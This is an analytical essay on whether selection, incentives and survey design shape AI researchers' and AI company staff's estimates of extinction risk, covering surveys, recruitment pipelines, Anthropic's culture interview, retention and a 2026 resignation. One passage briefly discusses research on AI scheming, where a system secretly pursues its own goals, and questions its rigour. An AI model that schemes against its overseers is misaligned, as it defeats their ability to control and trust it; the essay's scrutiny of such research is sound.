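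The direction of the bias is less certain than critics usually assume. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. But researchers who expect AI to become very powerful could worry more about extinction for that reason, so this kind of optimism might raise estimates of extinction risk.

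Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among roughly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts invited to take its survey in 2023. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. If many sceptics did the same, the survey lost their answers because of how it asked the questions.

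Choosing to attend an event can select people very strongly, even without job interviews or training. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports what an audience at Harvard thought before the event began. Their median answer was in the 40% to 60% band. The question was adapted from one asked of AI researchers in 2023, whose median answer was 5%. The audience weren't all researchers, the wording differed slightly and more than two years had passed, so self-selection cannot explain the whole difference.

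Survey teams often check for nonresponse bias by comparing respondents with non-respondents on things they can look up, such as country or seniority. This can't rule out the bias that matters here, because two equally senior professors in the same city can differ greatly in how much they worry about AI. A better test would be to offer a random half of the invited researchers a much larger payment. If that half responded at twice the rate of the others and gave a lower median estimate of risk, that would suggest that the researchers keenest to respond were also the most worried.

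Small surveys by news outlets have this problem too, and a larger margin of error. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This was probably the survel that the news site Cybernews ran online from 1 to 9 October, about a month after Coxon's resignation. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the Cybernews survey, states that almost 40% of the 103 respondents wanted to slow development. The two reports would agree if at least another tenth wanted to stop it.

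With 103 respondents, the margin of error is about ten percentage points even for a random sample, so the survey can't show whether a majority of researchers hold this view. Playtech reports that 64% of respondents found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but 49% expected AI's long-term effect to be good. Most thought the main dangers would come from how people use AI.

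### Does the question create the worry?

Dietterich objected that asking for the probability of extinction already suggests that extinction is a serious possibility. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) add that such questions hide researchers' uncertainty and treat them as if they had special access to the future. They also note that AI Impacts has a particular interest in existential risk.

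Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, answers critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She thinks people underestimate the surveys because of misunderstandings, which she attributes partly to her terse write-up of the 2022 survey. For example, few respondents seem to have skipped the subject of extinction, though the 2023 figures could suggest otherwise. The 5% median from that year comes from 1,321 of 2,778 respondents, but AI Impacts put differently worded questions about extinction to its respondents, and Grace reports that 97% and 95% answered some version of the two main types. In the December 2024 survey, 1,489 of the 1,580 respondents answered the question behind the 10% median. These answer rates don't account for people like Dietterich, who never became respondents.

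In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers who had written AI papers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They left the question open to avoid suggesting an answer. Only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. The team concludes that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology.

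The 3% figure for existential risk depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. It put alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI, unspecified fears about safety, and human disempowerment in separate categories. With existential risk included, the five categories add up to about 12%. That is an upper limit for these worries, because one answer could count in up to three categories and some of these people were probably not thinking of extinction. But someone who feared losing control of a superintelligent machine could easily have been left out of the 3%.

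The result doesn't contradict AI Impacts' median either. A researcher can think AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and still worry most about fake news, which she considers certain.

O'Donovan and colleagues also found that only 9% of their respondents thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, which is harder to reconcile with a 10% median. A person who expected a one-in-ten chance of extinction would need to expect enormous benefits to think the risks didn't outweigh them. Some researchers may expect such benefits, but others may give 10% as a polite way of saying that they don't know, without letting the number affect anything else they think about AI.

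Asking an open question doesn't solve the problem of nonresponse. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors and report a response rate of 7.6%, but that rate includes everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses they analysed come from 4.3% of the people they contacted. Researchers tired of hearing about extinction might have been especially willing to answer a survey about AI's effects on society, just as worried researchers might have been willing to answer Grace's.

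The definition of a catastrophe matters as much as the form of the question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if society carried on as usual. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, so an expert could agree with all 18 judgements and still think that extinction was out of the question.

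Forecasters themselves can misreport what they asked. An early version of *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel on AI, reported a 23% chance that progress by 2030 would be rapid. Panellists had actually estimated what share of the panel would later pick the rapid scenario as the closest match. This is different from the probability of rapid progress, because a panellist who was sure that 23% of her colleagues would pick that scenario could also be sure that most would not. The institute corrected the wording after titotal and others objected.

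### Companies and universities

AI researchers show some of the pattern found in older surveys of toxicologists, in which industry staff usually saw less danger than academics. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers at firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Almost none of the researchers at firms named AI's environmental effects as their main worry, compared with 2% of those at universities. Their employers pay for the electricity, so they may be overlooking this problem because it suits them. But they were also more likely to name hype (7% versus 4%), an unlikely choice for people who want to promote their employer's products.

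In Field's survey, industry respondents were a little more likely than academics to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, but less likely to say that safety work wastes time. The industry averages appear to come from only 14 people, so neither difference means much.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most serious risks. Academics were more sceptical than staff at frontier AI companies that it would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities.

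"Industry" includes very different employers, which may explain the conflict. An engineer who builds fraud detectors for a bank and a researcher at Anthropic would both choose that category in a survey. People who expect superintelligence have a strong reason to apply to Anthropic, and the bank has no reason to prefer them. Staff at frontier companies also see unreleased models, so they may know something that academics don't. Believing in explosive growth also makes their work and their shares seem more valuable. The interviews can't separate these explanations.

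AI researchers also differ from the toxicologists in that many see their technology as both dangerous and beneficial, whereas people who like a technology usually see little danger in it. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey by Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. So an employer that recruited AI enthusiasts would not necessarily end up with staff who think AI is safe. Among O'Donovan and colleagues' own respondents, those who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%), and also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

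### Specialists and superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. Most don't work on AI, so they have less to lose than AI researchers if the technology turns out to be disappointing or dangerous. If jobs in AI distort researchers' judgement, the two groups should disagree.

AI specialists and outsiders hardly differ on some questions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports when specialists and superforecasters, surveyed in April and May 2026, expected AGI to arrive under a demanding definition. Assuming that it arrives before 2100, the median specialist expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Specialists' jobs do not seem to have made them expect AGI much sooner than outsiders do. However, people who agree about when AGI will arrive can still disagree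 about whether it will kill everyone.

Answers to the second question vary widely. In the institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Even leaving out seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of estimates ran from about one in a million to 37%. Any average of such estimates depends heavily on the averaging method and on who took part.

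Specialists are also much less alarmed than the heads of AI companies. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of those leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The company leaders may have better information, or selection and self-interest may have affected them more. If their short-term forecasts keep proving more accurate than the panel's, it becomes harder to attribute their warnings to bias, at least about the speed of progress. A superforecaster's record is a weaker guide to the accuracy of their extinction forecasts, because nobody has a track record of predicting extinction.

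### What remains after a long debate

Researchers have brought opposing experts together in small groups for months of structured debate to see whether their estimates would move closer. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports that the estimates converged very little.

Both sides could have behaved this way while listening and reasoning honestly. Suppose Clara puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and David puts it at 0.1%. They then see a piece of evidence that both consider ten times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies their odds by ten, which moves Clara to 71% and David to about 1%. Although they agree completely about the evidence, the gap between their percentages has grown from about 20 points to 70. Clara's odds remain about 250 times David's. Much stronger evidence would bring both close to certainty,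 but a few months of discussion are unlikely to supply it.

The working paper *Why They Disagree* offers an alternative to explanations based on bias. It used several language models to break down the arguments of prominent optimists and pessimists on Lex Fridman's podcast, and sorted their disagreements into definitions, facts, causes and morals. On existential risk, the two sides disagreed mainly about causes. The paper describes this as a dispute over design and emergence in complex systems, or roughly, whether a system does what its designers intend or develops behaviour that nobody designed. The two sides disagreed little about moral values.

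This division closely resembles Field's two clusters. Someone who believes in design will tend to see AI as a controllable tool, and someone who believes in emergence will expect it to become an uncontrollable agent. A survey of 111 mostly ordinary researchers and an analysis of famous podcast guests found much the same split, which is encouraging. Crude accusations of bad faith are also less plausible, because each side's conclusion follows fairly naturally from its premise.

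But a difference in premises doesn't rule out motivated reasoning. On Kunda's account, even motivated thinkers need a reasonable case for what they want to believe, and a causal premise can supply one. The working paper makes no claim about why the speakers argue as they do, and it acknowledges that what people say in public may differ from the reasoning that led to their opinion.

Asking about other subjects could help test whether someone believes a premise or just finds it convenient in arguments about AI. A person who believes that complex systems escape their designers' control should also worry more than most people about new financial products or engineered viruses. If she applies the principle only to AI, something else is probably influencing her views on AI.

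Work could also change the assumptions people reason from without giving them a motive to favour a conclusion. A safety researcher who tries to make AI systems misbehave will mostly remember cases where the design failed, while an engineer who sells working products will mostly remember cases where it succeeded. Each could honestly generalise from experience without being influenced by pay or loyalty.

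## Records of hiring and retention

Surveys of AI staff rarely show what people believed before they took the job. Records of hiring and departures fill part of this gap. They seldom include anyone's estimate of the risk from AI, but they show who applied, who rejected applicants and on what grounds, and how many people left.

### The path into a non-profit

Few people join an AI-risk non-profit straight from an ordinary job search. A typical recruit starts as a computer science student curious about the ethics of AI. She joins a student group that reads books such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, then finds online forums about how AI will shape humanity's future. She may get advice from 80,000 Hours, which helps people choose careers that do a lot of good. After that she might enter a prize competition, win a fellowship and live on a grant until she gets a permanent job.

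Some people drop out at each step, and others fail to get through.

| Step | Who does the filtering | What helps a person continue |
|---|---|---|
| Student group | The students themselves | Enough interest to give up an evening a week |
| Career advice | The student and her adviser | Wanting a career that does as much good as possible |
| Forums | Readers and moderators | Writing that existing members respect |
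| Fellowship | Mentors | Research skill and interest in the mentor's topic |
| Grant | Donors | A project that might reduce a risk the donor takes seriously |
| First job | Managers of a small team | Skill, motivation and often a personal connection |

Student groups work mostly by self-selection, since anyone who finds talk of superintelligence silly will stop coming. But they also persuade people with arguments, such as a student who joins out of curiosity and starts to worry after reading Bostrom. Her later employer will see only a worried applicant.

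Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a stricter filter at the AI Alignment Forum, where new members must first earn "significant trust" from existing ones, for example by posting good work on LessWrong, a larger forum. The moderators don't consider a job in alignment sufficient.

Fellowships have become competitive. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer reports that its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. Selection this strict can favour worried people even if nobody intends it. Mentors might, for example, give worried applicants higher ratings because those applicants have read more of the mentors' papers. If ratings have a correlation of only 0.3 with worry about AI, and mentors accept the 5% of applicants they rate highest, fellows will be about 0.6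 standard deviations more worried than the average applicant. If mentors accepted half of all applicants, the difference would be about 0.24.

The large number of applications could also weaken selection by belief, because a fashionable field attracts people who mainly want a career. In 2024, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe attributed the popularity of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside AI models, to students needing advisers, funders needing people to fund, and free pizza.

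Most of the grants come from a small circle of donors. American government agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so organisations rely on private donors who worry about advanced AI. Many of these donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. One donor in 2022 was the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, which closed when the exchange went bankrupt. The best-known donor today is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups and researchers preparing for advanced AI. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which criticises this funding arrangement.

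Donors can favor researchers who worry about AI risk without asking anyone what they believe. If a researcher proposes to show that superintelligence is nothing to fear, a donor who wants to reduce the danger will probably see better uses for the money, even if the researcher is honest and capable. This is arguably a mistake even by the donor's own standards, because good evidence that the danger was slight would free hundreds of millions of dollars for other causes, such as malaria nets.

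Several mild filters in a row can have a large effect. Suppose 5% of computer science students are highly concerned about AI. If a concerned person is twice as likely as anyone else to continue at each of the six steps, concerned people will make up 77% of those who reach a first job. If they are 1.5 times as likely to continue, the figure is 37%. No manager has to reject anyone for disagreeing, so employers could truthfully deny hiring people for their beliefs even if most of their staff agree.

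### Hiring people you know

The last step on the path often depends on already knowing the person who is hiring. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants to his new team, Dovetail, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to check a stranger from the internet. Most people who have hired for a small team would probably agree.

Managers who hire acquaintances tend to hire people who share their views. Suppose 80% of a manager's acquaintances in the field are highly concerned about AI, compared with 30% of equally skilled strangers. If she fills three-quarters of her posts with acquaintances and the rest with strangers, and never asks anyone about risk, about 68% of her staff will be highly concerned. If she hired only strangers, the figure would be 30%.

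METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, shows how closely these organisations are connected. It grew out of Paul Christiano's alignment non-profit, its founder and several of its researchers came from frontier AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. The staff from AI companies may well make METR better at its job, since people who have built such models know how to test them. But an outsider who hears the same warning from a donor, a testing organisation and a company's safety team should not treat it as three separate opinions.

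University departments have selected in the opposite direction. According to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, most academics until quite recently considered alignment "very fringe". Saphra compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. A student who worried about extinction therefore had good reason to avoid an academic career, or to keep quiet until she had a secure post. Some of the scepticism that surveys find among academics may result from this, so it isn't a neutral standard for judging the non-profits.

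### When the same people produce the evidence

A field that recruits from a small circle may also get much of its evidence from that circle. In a 2023 LessWrong post, Krueger listed the reasons AI safety researchers outside universities tend to give for not publishing in the usual machine-learning venues. They say that everyone they want to talk to already works with them, that they don't know how to write that kind of paper, and that they are too busy. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, adds that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers equivalent to three years in other fields.

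Hobbhahn's reason is respectable, but it makes a belief in rapid progress harder to correct. Someone who expects superintelligence within two years has no time to wait for outside reviewers, who are among the people most likely to question that expectation. Skipping outside review may matter less than this suggests, because peer review in computer science is in a poor state. Transformer reports that overworked academics increasingly leave their reviews to ChatGPT.

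Some researchers have applied the same criticism to studies of scheming, where an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. They take the risk seriously, but they point out that a small, tight-knit group writes most of the papers claiming to find such behaviour, and that its members already expected superhuman AI soon. They fear that confirmation bias will mislead this research, as it misled well-meaning scientists who studied language in apes 50 years ago.

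Hiring can affect what counts as evidence inside an organisation. A safety researcher may truthfully say that test results made her more worried. But if worried people chose the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, an outsider can't treat her change of mind as independent of the organisation's hiring. One remedy would be for a sceptic to help design each test and agree beforehand what result would count as scheming.

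### Should an organisation hire people who agree with it?

A charity that tries to prevent extinction can't tell at the end of the year whether it has succeeded, so it can't pay its staff by results. If it has only six employees, it also can't spare one to supervise the other five. A researcher who privately thought the subject was nonsense could spend two years writing clever papers that helped her find a better job, and her manager might never notice. The charity therefore has good reason to want people who will choose useful work when nobody is checking.

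But this argument only justifies screening for motivation. Wanting to prevent extinction is a value, whereas thinking that AI has a 30% chance of causing it is a belief about the facts. If an organisation hires people who share that belief as well, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and nobody will be there to point them out. Junior staff may also defer to senior colleagues they admire, who may then take this deference as confirmation that they were right.

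It is difficult to screen applicants for how much they care without also screening for how worried they are about AI. An interviewer can easily hear an applicant's worry but can't see how much she cares, and so may treat worry as a sign of caring. Even a careful interviewer would meet mostly worried applicants, because someone who wants to save lives and thinks AI is safe will probably apply elsewhere, such as to a malaria charity.

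Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at only 0.1% could still sincerely want to prevent it, because in a world of about eight billion people that chance amounts to about eight million expected deaths. If an organisation hired a few such people, its staff would be no less motivated, and it would gain colleagues with reason to question everyone else's estimates.

### Anthropic's culture interview

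Anthropic is much larger than any AI-risk non-profit, and it openly screens applicants for their values. Gomez reports in *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture* that chief executive Dario Amodei told investors in November 2026 that every hire goes through a culture interview. Even applicants for administrative and policy jobs must do so, according to the Vietnamese news site Znews, which summarised a Washington Post investigation. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*, which draws on a Bloomberg Businessweek feature, describes up to five rounds of interviews and tests, and says that failing the culture interview almost always ends an application.

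Anthropic's interview covers values, worldview and ethical dilemmas. One applicant told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that an interviewer had asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. Other applicants remembered a milder question about safety measures that might reduce revenue. A former employee said that Anthropic suggests questions to its interviewers but doesn't fully script them. Applicants also have to describe a moral quandary they have faced. One told the *Washington Post* that, before the interview, they had to read Amodei's essays on the good and bad futures AI could bring.

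Accounts differ on when the interview began to include the question about the shares. Two former employees told Mills that it had not been part of the process, while posts on Blind, an anonymous site for discussing employers, indicate that candidates were hearing it in 2025. Both could be right if the former employees had left by then. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has said that the company had such an interview from its first day. But in 2021, a question about losing the value of one's shares would have been a poor test of priorities, because the shares were worth so little.

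The interview question tests whether applicants would put safety before money, not whether they expect AI to kill everyone. An engineer who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could honestly accept losing her shares to remove that risk. But the question assumes that a company might one day have good reason to abandon AI, and applicants who find that absurd will struggle to answer well. The interview therefore probably rejects many of the most dismissive applicants but does little to separate the fairly worried from the very worried.

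Amodei told investors that Anthropic turns down jerks, people who steal the show and people who "aren't oriented towards the public benefit". His list doesn't include beliefs about AI. The Decoder reports that the company expects candidates to think critically about Anthropic itself. Znews, by contrast, says that Anthropic selects people for absolute agreement with the chief executive's vision, and repeats a claim that a recruiter told a rejected candidate the interview was a test of willingness to join the cult. The recruiter may have been joking, and one remark isn't enough to establish how interviewers mark the answers. The reported questions suggest that Anthropic wants people who take the mission seriously, but they don't show that it rejects anyone for disagreeing with Amodei about the probability of disaster.

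Anthropic could measure whether its interviews favor applicants who are worried about AI risk. It could ask all applicants for a written estimate of the risk, hide the estimates from the interviewers, and later compare the estimates of those who passed with those of applicants who failed. If the two groups gave similar estimates, the interview would not explain why staff are worried.

### Applicants who choose the company first

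Interviewers can only choose among people who apply, and many applicants already like what they have heard. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom came because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. At a 2024 conference, he said he asked them to write their reasons in a document, and claimed that after about five such documents a rival gets sick of it and copies the practice.

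If Amodei is right, many of Anthropic's staff approved of its approach to safety before they owned any shares. That counts against the theory that pay produced those views. His account is second-hand, however, and recruits have an obvious reason to give a new boss a flattering explanation for joining.

The documents may also affect the people who write them. In the essay-writing experiments, students came to view a position they had opposed more favorably after arguing for it. If a recruit already admires Anthropic, her opinion has less room to improve, but she still starts her job by writing down why her employer is better than its rivals. At an AI company, that is the belief self-interest seems most likely to distort.

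Staff continue to hear about the mission after they join. Every two weeks Amodei addresses the whole company at a meeting known as a Dario Vision Quest, where he talks about AI, geopolitics and the future of society and encourages discussion. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropic's Secret Weapon Is Its Cult of Safety* quotes Boris Cherny, one of the lead engineers, as saying that anyone at the company, if taken aside, would say they were there to make AI safe. That may be true, but it would also be the natural thing to say in a company where everyone had passed the same interview and attended the same meetings.

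### Can applicants learn the right answers?

Anthropic pays salaries of up to $850,000, plus shares. The Decoder reports that some applicants spend an average of $4,600 on coaching, which current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic provide anonymously. Aline Lerner, founder of an interview preparation company, told Bloomberg that spending a few thousand dollars makes sense if it raises your salary by $200,000.

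Much of this coaching must concern the technical rounds, but applicants can also prepare for questions about their values, especially when earlier candidates have posted the questions online. One writer on Blind described answering honestly that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and sensing that the interviewer didn't like it, so applicants who have read the post know to avoid that answer.

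Suppose half of all applicants genuinely put safety first. If 60% of them and 10% of the rest pass the culture interview, 86% of those who pass are genuine. Now suppose half of the other applicants learn what to say, and their pass rate rises to 50%. The genuine share of those who pass falls to 67%.

If interviews screened perfectly for concern about AI, the staff's concern would be mostly a product of recruitment. When coaching helps unconcerned candidates pass, more of the staff arrive without strong views, and any who later become worried must have changed their minds after joining. Outsiders could learn more from these changes of mind, but people who faked concern to get the job may keep faking it to get promoted.

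### Who stays

SignalFire, a venture capital firm, published research in 2025 on how long people stay at AI companies. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives the share of each company's hires who were still there after two years, and Mint's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war* gives the number of engineers each company hired for every one it lost.

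| Company | Staff still there after two years | Engineers hired for each one lost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (Google) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 |

The figure for Anthropic covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, when the company was small. If it hired 200 people in that time, chance could easily produce the two-point lead over Google DeepMind. The lead over OpenAI is too large to dismiss as chance. If departures were spread evenly over the two years, Anthropic lost about 11% of these staff a year and OpenAI about 18%.

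SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. If these ratios compare numbers of moves, differences in company size explain part of them. If one company has twice as many engineers as the other, it has twice as many who could leave, so a ratio of eight in total moves would be a ratio of four per engineer. SignalFire expected some imbalance because Anthropic was the hot new startup and DeepMind had a larger team with many long-serving staff, but it called the scale of the shift striking.

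When employees move between companies, the companies' staffs can become less alike in their beliefs even if no one changes their mind. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 employees, half of them highly concerned about AI. If 100 of the concerned employees move from the first company to the second, the highly concerned share falls to 44% at the first and rises to 55% at the second, while the share across the industry stays the same.

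Some evidence suggests that OpenAI loses worried people in particular. The OpenAI employee who posts as leogao believes that colleagues who care a lot about extinction often leave because of the stress. A former researcher there told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. Another former employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for anything unflattering, and said this affected which projects people were willing to start. That alone would have made Anthropic more attractive to a researcher who wanted to write about AI's dangers.

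But engineers also change jobs for reasons unrelated to extinction. Michael Shamos, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Mint that mission and culture matter more when competing offers are similar in size, and that people want to work for whichever company has the best model at the time. Amodei believes Meta's expensive recruitment drive in 2025 failed to tempt most of his staff because Meta couldn't buy alignment with the mission. Meta apparently also thought the mission mattered, since, according to Bloomberg Opinion, it tried to win over Anthropic's staff by promising to move away from releasing models that anyone can use and alter, a practice many of them considered dangerous.

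### What "regrettable" leaves out

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei reveals four types of people* reports that Anthropic, in its filing for a stock-market listing, put "regrettable" attrition at about 1% in the year to 30 September 2026. Amodei said in November 2026 that all seven founders and more than three-quarters of the first 100 employees were still at the company.

Employers generally call a departure "regrettable" if they would have liked to prevent it. The usual definition excludes dismissals, as well as resignations by people the employer was content to lose. The employer decides which departures count, and it may be content to lose an employee who has stopped believing in the mission. The figure for regrettable departures could therefore omit those that matter most for selection by belief.

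Znews reports that Anthropic investigated a leak of Amodei's views on accepting money from the Middle East and dismissed the person it identified as the source. That departure probably would not count. Jacob Coxon resigned during the year the filing covers, but an outsider can't tell whether the company regretted his departure.

Suppose Anthropic had an average of 3,000 employees that year, 70% of them highly concerned about AI. If only 1% left, all 30 of them unconcerned, the share of concerned staff would rise to just 71%. But if another 270 people left whom the company did not regret losing, and 240 of the 300 who left were unconcerned, the share would rise to about 76%. Both cases are consistent with a regrettable attrition rate of 1%.

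The earlier SignalFire figure suggests that total attrition could be much higher than regrettable attrition, since losing 20% of a group over two years is much more than losing 1% a year. Some of the difference may be because departures have fallen since then, or because SignalFire counted a different group of people, but the two figures still should not be compared as though they measured the same thing.

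Fast growth also keeps attrition low for a while. Anthropic's workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in late September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Don't apply to Anthropic if you're only 'technically talented'*. Bloomberg Opinion put it at roughly 2,000 in February 2026. If that is right, more than 60% of the staff in September had been there for less than eight months, and people seldom leave a sought-after job so soon. The company's retention of its first 100 employees is more informative because they have had years to leave, but they make up less than 2% of the present staff.

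### Shares that keep people

People may also stay because leaving would cost them a lot of money. Employees at technology companies are usually paid partly in shares that they come to own over several years. Suppose an employee was granted shares in March 2025, when Anthropic was valued at $61.5 billion, and must stay another year to own $100,000 worth of them at that price. When the listing valued the company at $1.35 trillion, those shares would have been worth about $2.2 million, ignoring any new shares issued in between. If she resigned before the year was up, she would lose them regardless of her views on AI.

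In 2025 Anthropic also rewarded long service by offering to buy back some shares from current and former staff who had been with the company for at least two years, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Each person could sell up to a fifth of their holdings, to a maximum of $2 million. The offer gave someone who had been there for 20 months a strong reason to stay another four, but no reason to stay longer than that, since former staff could also sell.

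By the November listing, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the initial share price, according to Fore. Stakes may have differed widely between early and recent recruits, but The Week's *Anthropic* reports that nearly all of the staff had become millionaires.

In the earlier hiring example, unconcerned staff left four times as often as concerned staff, which steadily made the organisation more uniform. Rising share prices weaken this effect by giving unconcerned staff a financial reason to stay too. A 1% departure rate while share prices are rising doesn't show that staff believe in the mission, and so few departures do little to make their beliefs more alike. Any agreement among them must come mostly from hiring or from what happens to people at work.

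The pressure may reverse once staff own their shares outright and can sell them. Someone with $40 million can afford to resign over a disagreement, or because she is tired. Departures in the years after the listing should therefore be better evidence of what employees believe than departures in the year before it, particularly if the company publishes the total number.

### What growth does to selection by belief

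Amodei is reportedly concerned that some new recruits join Anthropic more for the money than for the mission. Eastern Eye's *Why Dario Amodei went from leaving OpenAI over principles* cites an Axios report based on a person familiar with internal discussions. An anonymous account of private remarks is weak evidence, but Amodei says he spends 40% to 50% of his time on talent and culture, so if the report is accurate, he is well placed to know. He would also be admitting that a culture interview can't reliably keep such people out.

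Selection by belief should weaken as a company grows, even if its standards for skill stay the same. If a company always hires the most worried people from a pool of 20,000 with the right abilities, its first 940 recruits will be about 2.1 standard deviations more worried than the pool average. If it then expands to 5,300, the additional recruits will be only about 1.1 standard deviations above that average, because the company has already hired the most worried people.

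Real recruitment is never this strict, and the applicant pool doesn't stay the same size. The rise in applications to MATS shows that many more people want to work on AI safety than three years earlier, and a famous company can attract worried applicants who had never heard of it in 2022. If the number of worried applicants grows as fast as the company, its recruits can remain just as worried. But stakes worth $40 million also attract applicants who aren't worried, and they have a strong incentive to learn what interviewers want to hear.

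The recruits who worry Amodei, those who join for the money, may be the most useful witnesses for an outsider. If one of them comes to fear extinction after a year of working with unreleased models, selection at the point of hiring can't explain the belief, because he arrived without it. He might have been persuaded by the evidence, the company's fortnightly meetings or the wish to fit in.

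## What staff and former staff say

Only staff can say what they believe about AI risk, because hiring and retention figures show just who joined an organisation and who left. In September 2026, many staff of AI companies stated their beliefs publicly, most of them after one colleague resigned.

### A resignation and its replies

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and explained why in a thread on X. He had spent three years helping to train new models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he accused both of gambling with everyone's lives. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as insisting that the fear of extinction he described among AI developers was not a marketing stunt. If anything, he wrote, many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but he heard the same people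 express fear in private.

His denial is almost no evidence, because someone running a marketing stunt would deny it too. His claim about executives is more useful because it can be tested. It would be false if their private messages turned out to be as calm as their interviews. The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday* reports that one Anthropic employee wrote in a company chat that Coxon had taken "the group chat" public, but that message doesn't show what executives had said.

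Coxon's general claim also fits badly with another post in the same thread. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) reports that he thought many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them well. TechSpot dates his time at OpenAI from July 2023 to July 2026, so he had been at Anthropic for only about two months and knew much more about the company where he thought many staff had not grasped the danger. He will mostly have heard from his own team at Anthropic, though a newcomer can learn a lot in two months at a company that talks about AI risk as much as it does.

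Evan Hubinger backed Coxon within an hour and a half. Besides giving his estimate of more than 10%, he said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. In a follow-up, he said he thought the risk from present models was low, but he was worried about superintelligence that might arise once AI systems improve themselves.

The follow-up affects how much weight outsiders should give to inside knowledge. VandeHei and Allen think it would be reckless not to take these staff seriously, since they see models that the public hasn't seen. Hubinger can report how fast Anthropic's models are improving and how they behave in tests, which outsiders should want to know. But his 10% chance of extinction also depends on a theory about what much more capable systems would do, and he has no inside knowledge of those, because nobody at Anthropic has seen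 a superintelligence.

Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected posts in which other staff described what their colleagues think. Anna Wang, who moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view common among her peers. Alex Turner, who left DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. He added that his job had been to think about how to stop this. People in such jobs mostly talk to others in similar jobs, so they can easily overestimate how many engineers elsewhere in the company agree with them.

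Staff also disagree about which of their colleagues are most worried. Samuel Marks, who Fortune (2026) notes was writing in a personal capacity, said that concern rises with seniority. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*, which retells a later Axios report, says that several employees of frontier companies complained that executives have lost touch with how severe the risks are. Both could be true if senior scientists are more worried than senior managers. Or executives may be as worried as Marks says, but their staff may infer otherwise from their decisions.

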